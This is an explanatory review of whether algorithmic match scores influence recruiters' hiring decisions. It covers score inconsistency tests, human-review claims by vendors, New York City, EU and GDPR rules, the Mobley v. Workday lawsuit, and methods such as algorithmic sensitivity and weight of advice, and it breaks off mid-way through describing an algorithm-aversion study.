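# Do algorithmic scores influence recruiters? The evidence on decision aids in hiring

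## How algorithmic scores reach recruiters

In hiring, an algorithmic score is a number, rank, colour band or "recommend / do not recommend" label that software gives a job applicant. The software is usually a decision aid, meaning its output is advice and a person formally makes the decision. That person may be a recruiter, either in the employer's human resources department or at an outside agency, or the hiring manager, who usually leads the team with the vacancy.

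Suppose a recruiter filling a legal officer's post reads an applicant's CV beside a software match score of 5.5 out of 10, then rejects the applicant. She may have judged the CV independently and would have rejected the applicant even if the software had shown 7.2 or no score. Or the 5.5 may have made the CV seem weaker to her than it otherwise would have. The employer's records would look the same in both cases, so counting how often recruiters and software agree cannot show whether the scores influence recruiters.

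### Where scores appear

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. They interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025, then catalogued the AI functions of hiring products that came up in the interviews. They found AI functions in the first four stages but none in the offering stage.

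During job design, there are no applicants to score, but software may write the job description that a later tool compares CVs against. During sourcing, recruiters look for people who have not applied, and software filters or ranks the profiles in a database for them. Database filtering was the most common function in the catalogue and existed well before ChatGPT.

Recruiters are most likely to see a score for a particular application during screening. The score often comes from the applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to store and process applications, but recruiters can also get one from other tools. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and the job description, and called the result "a helpful tip".

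Some products also score interviews. The campaign group Privacy International tested one of them, the recruitment platform Talenteria, for its report *Humanless Resources?* (2026). A synthetic interviewer asks the candidate pre-set questions on video, the software scores the answers, and the recruiter receives the score with a recording and a transcript. No new score arrives at the offer stage, but the old ones may still be on file. Privacy International suggests that a recruiter who takes over a candidate whom a colleague accepted despite a low interview score may judge that candidate more harshly. This is a conjecture about anchoring, which the group did not test.

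The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, engaged with more than 30 employers over a year. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that these employers tended to use automation in the early stages of hiring, where it helps them handle large numbers of applications.

The meaning of a score also changes from stage to stage. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that "AI match score" can refer to several distinct decisions: which candidates to retrieve, whether a person meets the stated requirements, whether either side is likely to respond, and whom to recommend for interview. A recruiter who reads every match score as a measure of qualification will sometimes be mistaken, because the score may instead predict, for example, whether the person will answer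 a message.

### How many employers use them

The most usable recent figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals. SHRM surveyed members of its own research panel between 5 and 23 December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% said their HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported using AI in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in HR.

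The 27% figure covers any use of AI in recruiting, including scheduling interviews and writing job advertisements, so the share of organizations whose recruiters see scores is probably lower. The share of applicants who receive a score could well be higher, since large employers adopt AI more often and also take in more applications. The data are also unweighted, and the report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in its text and 1,722 in its methodology.

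Other surveys produce much larger numbers. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a CV-writing service, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI in hiring, but only 6% said that it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human resources employees, in which 73% used AI in hiring decisions. According to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of the same respondents said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. Differences in question wording hardly explain the gap between 6% and 65%, and both sponsors sell help with CVs, so neither figure is a sound basis for estimating how often a person reviews applications.

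The claim that 90% of employers use such systems also circulates widely. Privacy International repeats it without a source. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as over 90% of US employers, citing a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture.

### How a score is made and shown

Bommasani and colleagues describe in unusual detail the scoring system of pymetrics, a vendor that another company acquired in August 2022. Applicants to pymetrics' clients played 12 or 16 short online games instead of sending it a CV to score. The games were designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. The software turned each person's play into a large set of numerical features.

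For each client, pymetrics then trained a classifier, a model that learns to tell two groups apart. The first group consisted of at least 50 people whom the client already employed in the role. The second consisted of random profiles from the pymetrics database. By choosing which employees went into the first group, the client exercised its main influence over the model. When a new applicant had played the games, the model produced a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and a fixed cut turned it into advice:

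- *p* below 0.5: "do not recommend"
- *p* above 0.5: "recommend"

A high *p* means that the applicant played more like the chosen employees than like a random person in the database. It predicts good work only to the extent that people who play like those employees also do the job well, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of whether they do.

The cutoff also discards information. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels even though their scores are almost the same, while an applicant who scores 0.99 gets the same label as one who scores 0.51. Some clients preferred finer displays and split the favourable label into "recommend" and "highly recommend". The applicant tracking system sometimes showed the resulting three labels as red, yellow and green. Other clients had five tiers.

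An applicant with a *p* of 0.52 would be recommended under the two-label display and presumably yellow under the three-colour one. If the five tiers are equal fifths of the applicants, as the term "quintiles" suggests, she would typically land in the middle tier, because about 42% of applications fall below 0.5. The model's estimate is the same in all three displays, but a recruiter could easily read the first as an endorsement and the other two as lukewarm.

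Talenteria and Manatal, two tools that read CVs, give recruiters a match score and a written summary of how the candidate meets the requirements. Talenteria, which uses OpenAI's models for initial screening, scores candidates out of ten, while Manatal, an applicant tracking system, gives a percentage. Privacy International tested both and found no explanation on either platform of how the tool turned a CV into a score. Talenteria gave one candidate 7 out of 10, with a summary noting that the candidate had under three years of relevant experience, short of a seven-year threshold for a higher score, and that the experience lacked depth in legal advocacy.

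### Filtering and persuasion

A score can affect an applicant's chances in two ways. Its persuasive effect is the change it causes in a recruiter's judgement of an applicant whose file they read. Its filtering effect comes from determining which applications a recruiter opens. The legal officer's case at the start concerns persuasion, because the recruiter had the CV in front of her and could in principle have disagreed with the software. If the software had put that application in a rejection folder, or at the bottom of a list she never finished, she would not have judged the applicant at all.

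Scores can filter out applicants even when the system rejects no one automatically. A recruiter who sorts applicants by score, reads from the top and stops after finding enough good ones has filtered out the rest, though she could have opened every file. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues described her office's screening tool as "basically like a filter" that kept her from wasting time.

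The size of the applicant pool strongly affects which effect dominates. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications. At three minutes each, one recruiter would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, to read them all. The software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, or about 1,000 per position, which still leaves about 1,400 to read. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as rejection at this volume, though they do not know how hiring managers used the advice.

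In smaller pools, a low rank is less likely to rule an applicant out. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. Someone evidently read those applications and judged them better than their rank suggested. Researchers can study persuasion in this setting by comparing human judgements made with and without the score. An experiment in which every participant sees the same few CVs will measure persuasion but not filtering.

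The two effects can also act on the same applicant. If she scores just above the cutoff, a recruiter opens her file and sees a favourable label before reading it.

### Identical CVs, different scores

Privacy International tested the consistency of the scores on the two platforms in January and February 2026. On each platform, it created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten identical test candidates with the same CV, then sent one candidate to each listing. It did the same for a legal officer. It then sent all ten copies to a single listing, and repeated the one-to-one test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description. It also gave the same scripted answers in 16 Talenteria video interview sessions.

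| Identical material submitted | Platform | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written CV, legal officer | Talenteria | 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 |
| Human-written CV, technologist | Talenteria | 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10 |
| ChatGPT-written CV, technologist | Talenteria | 4.4 and 4.57 out of 10 |
| ChatGPT-written CV, technologist | Manatal | 55% and 78% |
| Scripted interview answers, legal officer | Talenteria | 4.9 and 6.0 out of 10 |

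Manatal's scores varied less for the human-written technologist CV, with eight of the ten copies scoring 28%. Talenteria's scores also varied when all the copies went to one listing, so small differences between listings cannot fully explain the variation.

The ChatGPT-written CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both platforms. For the technologist's post on Talenteria, the two ranges do not overlap, even though the ChatGPT version named no real employers or universities and still had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" under education. Privacy International suggests keyword matching may be the reason, which is plausible because ChatGPT had drawn on the language of the job description.

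The group also set Talenteria to send anyone who scored below 6 to a rejection folder. Every technologist scored below 6, but the software rejected only two, both with 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. In the legal officer test, it left three candidates uncategorised, two of whom were below the threshold.

Both interfaces display these scores prominently. Privacy International judged that the designs encouraged employers to rely on the score over the CV. At the time, neither let recruiters edit the score, but Talenteria has since let them replace its match score with their own.

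This was a small test of two products on free trials, using CVs for two kinds of job. Talenteria replied that it had moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and revised its scoring, so some of the results may no longer hold. Manatal did not reply. Privacy International did not compare the tools with people by giving the same CV to ten recruiters, or to one recruiter on ten different days, though it acknowledges that people are inconsistent too. The finding also does not apply to every kind of tool. A pymetrics model returns the same score whenever it receives the same game-play features, though a repeatable score can still be a poor one.

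Still, the legal officer results show why it matters how recruiters respond to scores. A recruiter who ignored the score would treat all ten copies of that CV alike. One who followed it closely, with a pass mark of 6, would reject the copy that scored 5.5 and interview the identical copy that scored 7.23. Relying on an accurate score might improve a recruiter's choices, but relying on the part of a score that changes from one submission to the next can only add error.

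## The assumption that a human makes the decision

An erratic score does little harm if the recruiter who sees it judges each application for herself. Vendors and employers rely on this reasoning when they say a hiring tool has a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or makes each decision the tool informs. They expect that person to catch the tool's errors, supply context it lacks and take responsibility for the result.

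*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of a Danish job portal, uses an existing distinction between a human in the loop, who makes the decision, and a human on the loop, who monitors a system and steps in only when needed. A recruiter filling a single vacancy can be in the loop for the applicants whose files she opens and at best on the loop for those ranked too low for her to reach.

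### What vendors say about human review

HireVue sells software that conducts and assesses video interviews. In a USA TODAY article republished by Money Talks News, the company's chief evangelist, Dina Taylor, said the software shows recruiters how a candidate's answers compare with the job requirements, does not label any answer as good or bad, and leaves the recruiter to "make that decision". The reporter adds that a human recruiter always makes the final decision.

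Many large employers use Workday's recruiting software. In public statements about a discrimination lawsuit against it, the company has said that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep control of the process.

An applicant may learn little from these statements even if they are true. Comparing an applicant with the job requirements is already an evaluation, and a recruiter can recognise an unfavourable result without the word "bad". The phrase "final decision" is also ambiguous. A person almost certainly decides who gets the offer, but most applicants are eliminated long before that, during screening, so the decision that matters for them is the decision to stop reading their application.

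Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study with Bommasani, told USA TODAY that she doubts many recruiters look at applicants with low scores. She regards the human in the loop as partly a legal defence. The same article cites a 2026 report by the recruiting software company Greenhouse, in which only 21% of recruiters and hiring managers were "very confident" that their systems were not filtering out qualified candidates.

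### What the reviewer would need

A recruiter can correct a score only if she sees the application. Bommasani and colleagues found that, of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received "do not recommend" for all ten. If employers treated that label as a rejection, as the researchers assume, no one considered these applicants for any of the ten positions.

She also needs time, which is scarce when a position draws as many applications as those at pymetrics did.

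The recruiter also needs information that the software did not use, or at least enough to check how it used the information it had. Amazon's hiring service, Connect Talent, shows recruiters assessment scores, interview transcripts and AI summaries without names, and it has no access to CVs. Removing names may well reduce bias. But a recruiter who works only from that screen won't know that a low-scoring candidate did the same job elsewhere for six years unless the candidate mentioned it.

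A recruiter's authority depends partly on what the employer permits and partly on what it makes easy. A recruiter who must write a justification each time she overrides a score, but not when she accepts it, has a reason to accept it.

The remaining condition is that the recruiter must judge independently of the score. This is the hardest condition to check, because a recruiter can meet all the others without it. Emilio Castilla, an MIT professor who studies how organizations manage talent, told USA TODAY that AI can make a biased decision look objective and therefore harder to question. If so, recruiters are less likely to question a biased score, even though their review is supposed to correct it.

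The Danish portal, Jobindex, meets several of these conditions unusually well. Its recruiters are responsible for the candidates they contact, can skip the software's recommendations, and can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers consider this workflow consistent with earlier researchers' preconditions for effective oversight. But recruiters who use the recommendations see them before starting their own search, so the list could still shape what they look for.

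TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends that employers record what the software highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed, and whether a score served as one input, a ranking or a cutoff. From such a log, an employer could tell that nobody opened a candidate's file, but not whether the score influenced a recruiter who opened the file and agreed with the score.

### New York City's Local Law 144

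Several laws nonetheless make an employer's duties depend on the part a human plays. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools every year, publish a summary and notify applicants who live in the city. It covers tools whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, an employer meets that test if it does any of the following with a score, tag, classification or ranking:

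- relies on it alone, with no other factors considered
- gives it more weight than any other criterion in a set
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision

A tool can fall outside the law if a person takes part in the screening, but not merely because a person makes the final hiring decision, since the city counts screening as an employment decision too. Suppose an employer's written policy gives the match score 40% of the weight, the recruiter's own rating of the CV 40%, and years of experience 20%. The score does not outweigh every other criterion, so the employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule someone's conclusion. If the policy gave the score 41% and the recruiter's rating 39%, the employer would need an audit because the score would carry the most weight.

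The written percentages may be a poor measure of the score's actual influence. If the recruiter sees the score before she rates the CV, it can affect her rating, which counts for 40%, in addition to carrying its own weight. The overruling test would probably not cover this, because she would not yet have reached a conclusion for the score to overrule. If she rated the CV first and then lowered her rating after seeing a poor score, the employer would find it harder to argue that the law did not apply. The order in which a screen displays information could therefore change an employer's legal position, yet neither the law nor the rule requires anyone to measure how much the score influences the recruiter.

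In practice, each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) worked with 155 student investigators who checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. They could not conclude that the others had broken the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have posted the audit where the investigators could not find it. It might also have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for enough to put the tool out of scope. An outsider can therefore confirm that an employer has complied but cannot establish that one has not, which the researchers call null compliance.

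Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its internal process. Employers also have an incentive to choose the description that avoids an audit. A published audit can give applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, whereas an employer that decides the requirement does not apply to it publishes nothing, and no formal procedure requires it to defend that decision.

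The published audits would not show whether scores influence recruiters. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. For a tool that scores applicants, an audit must report the share of each sex and racial group that scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, that figure reveals little about who gets an interview. For a tool that selects applicants, the city's rule gives the example of 40 out of 100 Hispanic women getting an interview "after use of" the tool. That number combines the effects of the software and the recruiter, and the audit does not have to separate them.

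In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was ineffective between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

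Both reviews looked at audits that companies had posted, so neither checked whether employers who had decided they did not need an audit were right. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Watching a recruiter work through a ranked list would at least show an investigator what the recruiter sees first.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

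Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, particularly where the system gives recommendations for a person to act on. The Article is unusually explicit in recognising that a human reviewer may not be independent. Awareness is a modest requirement, though, because a recruiter could complete training on automation bias, pass the test and still follow wrong scores as often as before. The Article sets no limit on how often that may happen and prescribes no way of measuring it, although the Act's general duties on testing and risk management could lead a careful provider to try.

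An employer would find it harder to avoid the EU AI Act than New York City's Local Law 144 by arguing that its recruiters make the decisions. Article 6 of the Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that perform only a preparatory task. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and software that uses personal data to evaluate applicants normally profiles them.

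None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, the date older papers give, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*.

### When a score is itself the decision

European data protection law already applies to these tools. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An employer could argue that a decision is not "solely" automated if a recruiter confirms each rejection with a click. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, however, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer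 must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision about her. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would owe her nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR.

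The ruling makes influence the legal test but does not define "strongly" or require anyone to measure the influence. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That is stronger evidence that banks' decisions agreed with the scores than that the scores influenced them, since a bank might have refused many of the same people based on its own records.

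The reasoning could extend to a recruiter who almost never interviews anyone below a cutoff. But the judgment concerned credit, and SCHUFA calculated its scores as an independent business. A hiring vendor often processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer, rather than the vendor, may be responsible for the automated decision.

Two more recent sets of rules try to define what the human must contribute. In the UK, provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are more specific. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer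 knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

California's conditions closely match the information and authority that a reviewer needs, and an investigator could check whether a reviewer meets them by interviewing her. They do not require her judgment to be independent of the score, so the regulations would treat a recruiter who met the conditions as the decision-maker however much the score influenced her.

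### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a lawsuit may force the parties to produce evidence about who decides. Chang (2026) recounts its history in *Algorithm as Agent*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the rejections often came within minutes, and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

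Federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, so his case depends on whether Workday acted as one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a group regardless of intent. She found it plausible that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employers' criteria by rote. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that this holding depended heavily on the degree of automation and authority the software allegedly had.

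To a vendor, the recruiter's power to override the software is evidence that the customer decides. Chang, who argues for holding vendors liable, uses it to support the claim that Workday can be the employers' agent. An agent acts subject to someone else's control, and an employer that can override individual results, reconfigure the tool or end the contract has that control, even if it seldom uses it.

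A vendor might argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent, because employers cannot inspect its proprietary rules or supervise them as they run. But that argument weakens the assurance that recruiters provide a check. If the employer cannot find out how the software reached a result, its recruiters would struggle to notice when the result is wrong.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed as a nationwide collective action on the age discrimination claim, with about 1.1 billion applications processed in the relevant period. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thinks an order of 6 March 2026 changed little (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). The latest ruling, in June 2026, was on another motion by Workday to dismiss claims. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the court let disability claims go forward on the theory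 that the software may penalise employment gaps, which can reflect illness. Duane Morris, another law firm, stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

Bussing explains that a court ruling on a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true. So no court has yet found that Workday's software rejected Mobley or that recruiters left his applications unopened.

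Those facts would matter at trial, because a plaintiff alleging disparate impact has to show that the challenged practice caused the disparity. A biased recommendation that recruiters ignored would not cause biased rejections. No statute prescribes how to measure a recommendation's effect, but both sides have reason to examine when each rejection went out, whether anyone had opened the file, and how often employers advanced people whom the software had marked down. Some of that evidence will be ambiguous. A rejection sent within minutes suggests that nobody read the CV, but the software may only have enforced a requirement the employer set, such as a professional licence. On Judge Lin's reasoning, such a rejection would do little to show that Workday took part in the decision.

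## How influence is defined and measured

Lawmakers have not specified how to measure a score's effect on a decision. Researchers largely agree that a score influences a recruiter's decision if she would have decided differently about the same applicant without the score or with a different one.

### Two decisions about one applicant

In the legal officer's case, the 5.5 influenced the recruiter if she would have interviewed the applicant after seeing a 7.2 or no score. Nobody can check this directly, because she makes only one decision about the applicant and cannot reread the CV as if she had never seen the 5.5.

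Researchers get round this by averaging over many applicants. Let Yᵢ(score) equal 1 if the recruiter would interview applicant *i* after seeing the score, and 0 if she would not. Let Yᵢ(no score) be her decision on the same applicant without it. Then

average effect of showing scores = E[Yᵢ(score) − Yᵢ(no score)]

where E stands for the average over all applicants. If a researcher decides at random whose scores the recruiter sees, the two groups of applicants will be alike apart from chance. The difference between their interview rates then estimates the average effect, even though nobody observed both decisions for any one person.

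The other version of the definition compares two scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, an experiment in university admissions, call this quantity algorithmic sensitivity:

AS(aᴴ, aᴸ) = E[Yᵢ(aᴴ) − Yᵢ(aᴸ)]

Here aᴴ is the more favourable score and aᴸ the less favourable one. If recruiters would interview 40% of applicants when shown aᴴ and 30% of the same applicants when shown aᴸ, algorithmic sensitivity is 0.10, or ten percentage points. A value near zero means that the score makes little or no difference on average. A negative value means that recruiters would interview fewer applicants when shown the more favourable score.

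Showing scores can change a recruiter's decisions even if her algorithmic sensitivity is zero. For example, she might read more carefully whenever there is a number on the screen, whatever the number is. An employer deciding whether to buy a scoring tool needs to know the overall effect of showing scores. An applicant whose CV scored 5.5 when an identical copy scored 7.23 has more reason to care about algorithmic sensitivity.

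Neither definition requires knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Lee and colleagues designed theirs for decisions with no objectively correct answer. Hiring is close to that in practice, because employers see how the people they hired perform but almost never learn how the applicants they didn't hire would have done.

The average effect of showing scores can be zero even when they change many decisions, for example if ten applicants gain interviews because of the scores and ten others lose them. Applicants also compete for a limited number of interviews, so one applicant's high score can displace another whose score the recruiter never saw. Comparing applicants with and without visible scores within one vacancy would count both the gain and the displacement, and so exaggerate the effect. Researchers can largely avoid this by showing or hiding all the scores for a vacancy,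 but they then need many vacancies.

Researchers can capture both filtering and persuasion by showing scores for some vacancies, hiding them for others, and counting interviews among everyone who applied. Comparing only the files that recruiters chose to open would measure neither properly, because seeing scores changes which files recruiters open.

### Why agreement is not influence

Employers' records usually contain only decisions that recruiters made when they could see the algorithm's score. An employer can use these records to calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of decisions in which the recruiter and the algorithm agree. The employer can learn little about the score's influence from this rate alone.

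Suppose the recruiter would select 40 applicants for interview without seeing the scores. The algorithm also selects 40, and 28 applicants are on both lists. Now suppose she sees the scores and selects 34 of the algorithm's 40 and 6 others.

| Number of applicants | Recruiter without scores | Recruiter with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both select | 28 | 34 |
| Only the recruiter selects | 12 | 6 |
| Only the algorithm selects | 12 | 6 |
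| Neither selects | 48 | 54 |
| Agreement | 76 | 88 |

Without seeing the scores, the recruiter agrees with the algorithm on 76 applicants, even though the algorithm has had no influence. Two people who each picked 40 names at random would agree on about 52. The recruiter and the algorithm agree more often because they use some of the same criteria.

With scores, agreement with the algorithm rose from 76 to 88 of the 100 decisions. If no decision moved away from the algorithm's choice, the scores changed 12 decisions, half of the original 24 disagreements. Six applicants gained an interview and six lost one.

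An employer that has only the second set of decisions cannot tell how much the software influenced the recruiter. She agreed with it in 88 cases and would have made the same decision anyway in 76 of them, but the records do not distinguish those 76 from the 12 in which she would have decided differently. The employer therefore cannot treat the 88 agreements as proof that the software is in charge, or the 12 remaining overrides as proof that the recruiter thinks for herself.

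Comparing selection rates for applicants the algorithm recommended and those it did not would also mislead the employer. With scores on the screen, the recruiter selects 85% of the recommended applicants and 10% of the rest, a gap of 75 percentage points. Without scores, she would have selected 70% and 20%, a gap of 50 points, so the scores widened the gap by 25 points.

The average effect over all 100 applicants is zero, because she selects 40 people either way. To find the influence, a researcher has to calculate the effect separately for the applicants the algorithm favoured, whose chances rose by 15 points, and for the others, whose chances fell by 10.

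*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for real bail cases. It tabulates a risk tool's recommendations against the decisions of a judge who saw them, and separately against decisions made without them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how to obtain such data through an experiment in which the researchers gave a judge the tool's scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases. An employer could do the same by hiding the scores for a random share of its vacancies. This would require no new software or measure of job performance, but the employer would have to let recruiters work without the tool for a while.

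### Weight of advice

In laboratory studies, researchers can often record what a person thought before the advice arrived. Participants make a first estimate, receive advice and then give a final estimate. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use it to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

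Suppose a recruiter rates a CV at 50 out of 100, then sees a score of 80 and settles on 65. She has moved 15 of the 30 points between her first rating and the score, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

The result can also fall outside that range. If she dropped from 50 to 40 after seeing the score of 80, the weight would be −0.33. If her first rating was 50, the score was 51 and her final rating was 53, the weight would be 3, even though she moved only three points. If her first rating equalled the score, the formula would divide by zero.

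Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that this may hide the true extent of the influence. They instead divide the size of the person's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the advice. This ratio always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. The recruiter who dropped from 50 to 40 on seeing an 80 would get 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2, as if she had followed the score a little.

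Influence is also hard to measure because people sometimes revise an estimate just because they looked again. A recruiter who notices a relevant qualification on her second reading may raise her rating towards the score without considering the score. To separate the effect of advice from the effect of a second look, researchers need either some participants who make a second estimate without advice, or a comparison in which everyone gets a second look and only the advice differs.

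Weight of advice is poorly suited to yes/no decisions. If "interview" is coded as 1 and "reject" as 0, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined whenever the recruiter's first decision matches the recommendation. In the hypothetical vacancy, this happens for 76 of the 100 applicants. For the other 24, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the share of disagreements in which she switched, 12 out of 24.

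The share of decisions that recruiters reverse after seeing a score is informative, but it omits changes in judgment that don't reverse a decision. If the pass mark is 50, a recruiter whose rating rises from 30 to 48 still rejects the applicant, so the measure misses the 18-point change. It also misses a recruiter who was hesitating over an applicant and becomes certain after seeing "recommend".

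This limitation affects much of the research on AI advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of AI-assisted decisions became much more common around 2020 and adopted the judge-advisor framework, but typically with models that predict a discrete label. Hiring tools produce both numerical scores and labels. Researchers can calculate weight of advice for a match score out of 100 if recruiters rate applicants on the same scale, but for a "do not recommend" label they can do little more than count how often recruiters change their decisions.

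Asking participants for a first estimate also changes the situation being studied. Most recruiters who use a scoring tool see the score with the application or before it, without first committing to an opinion of their own. A participant who has just typed "50" may be reluctant to change it, so weight of advice measured this way could understate a score's influence on recruiters who see it before forming an opinion.

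### What psychologists predict

Psychologists have several accounts of how people treat advice from software, and they lead to different expectations about recruiters.

Anchoring is the tendency to give the first piece of information too much weight, whether or not it is accurate or relevant. Rosbach and colleagues trace the idea to a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that an irrelevant anchor biased people's later judgements towards it. On this account, a recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 before she opens the CV starts from 5.5 and adjusts too little. Knowing that the software is erratic would not fully protect her, but seeing the score only at the end of the process might, because she would already have an opinion to start from.

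Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong. It is narrower than influence in general because it concerns only mistakes. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they accept a wrong output without checking it. A recruiter makes an error of omission when she overlooks a missing qualification because the software did not flag it. She makes an error of commission when she follows the software in rejecting an applicant for lacking a qualification that the CV plainly lists.

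Rosbach and colleagues tested both ideas on 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from software. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if an expert had first placed the image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate. This happened in about 7% of the assisted assessments.

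The denominator of that percentage includes all the assessments in which the software was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among cases where automation bias was possible must be higher. On the other hand, every expert worked first without the software and then with it, and some might have changed their answer on a borderline image the second time even without advice.

The experts' accuracy nevertheless improved overall with the software. In a statistical model of their final answers, the software's estimate carried nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and it carried more when they were under time pressure. Experts with more experience relied on it less. If recruiters are similar, a score should have the most influence on a junior recruiter with a long queue of applications, though Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that findings from other studies conflict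 on the effect of time pressure.

The phrase "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who ran five experiments on people's willingness to rely on a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and used real students' application data to predict how well the students had done. A model made the same predictions. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases with feedback on their own accuracy, the model's or both, while a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten cases.

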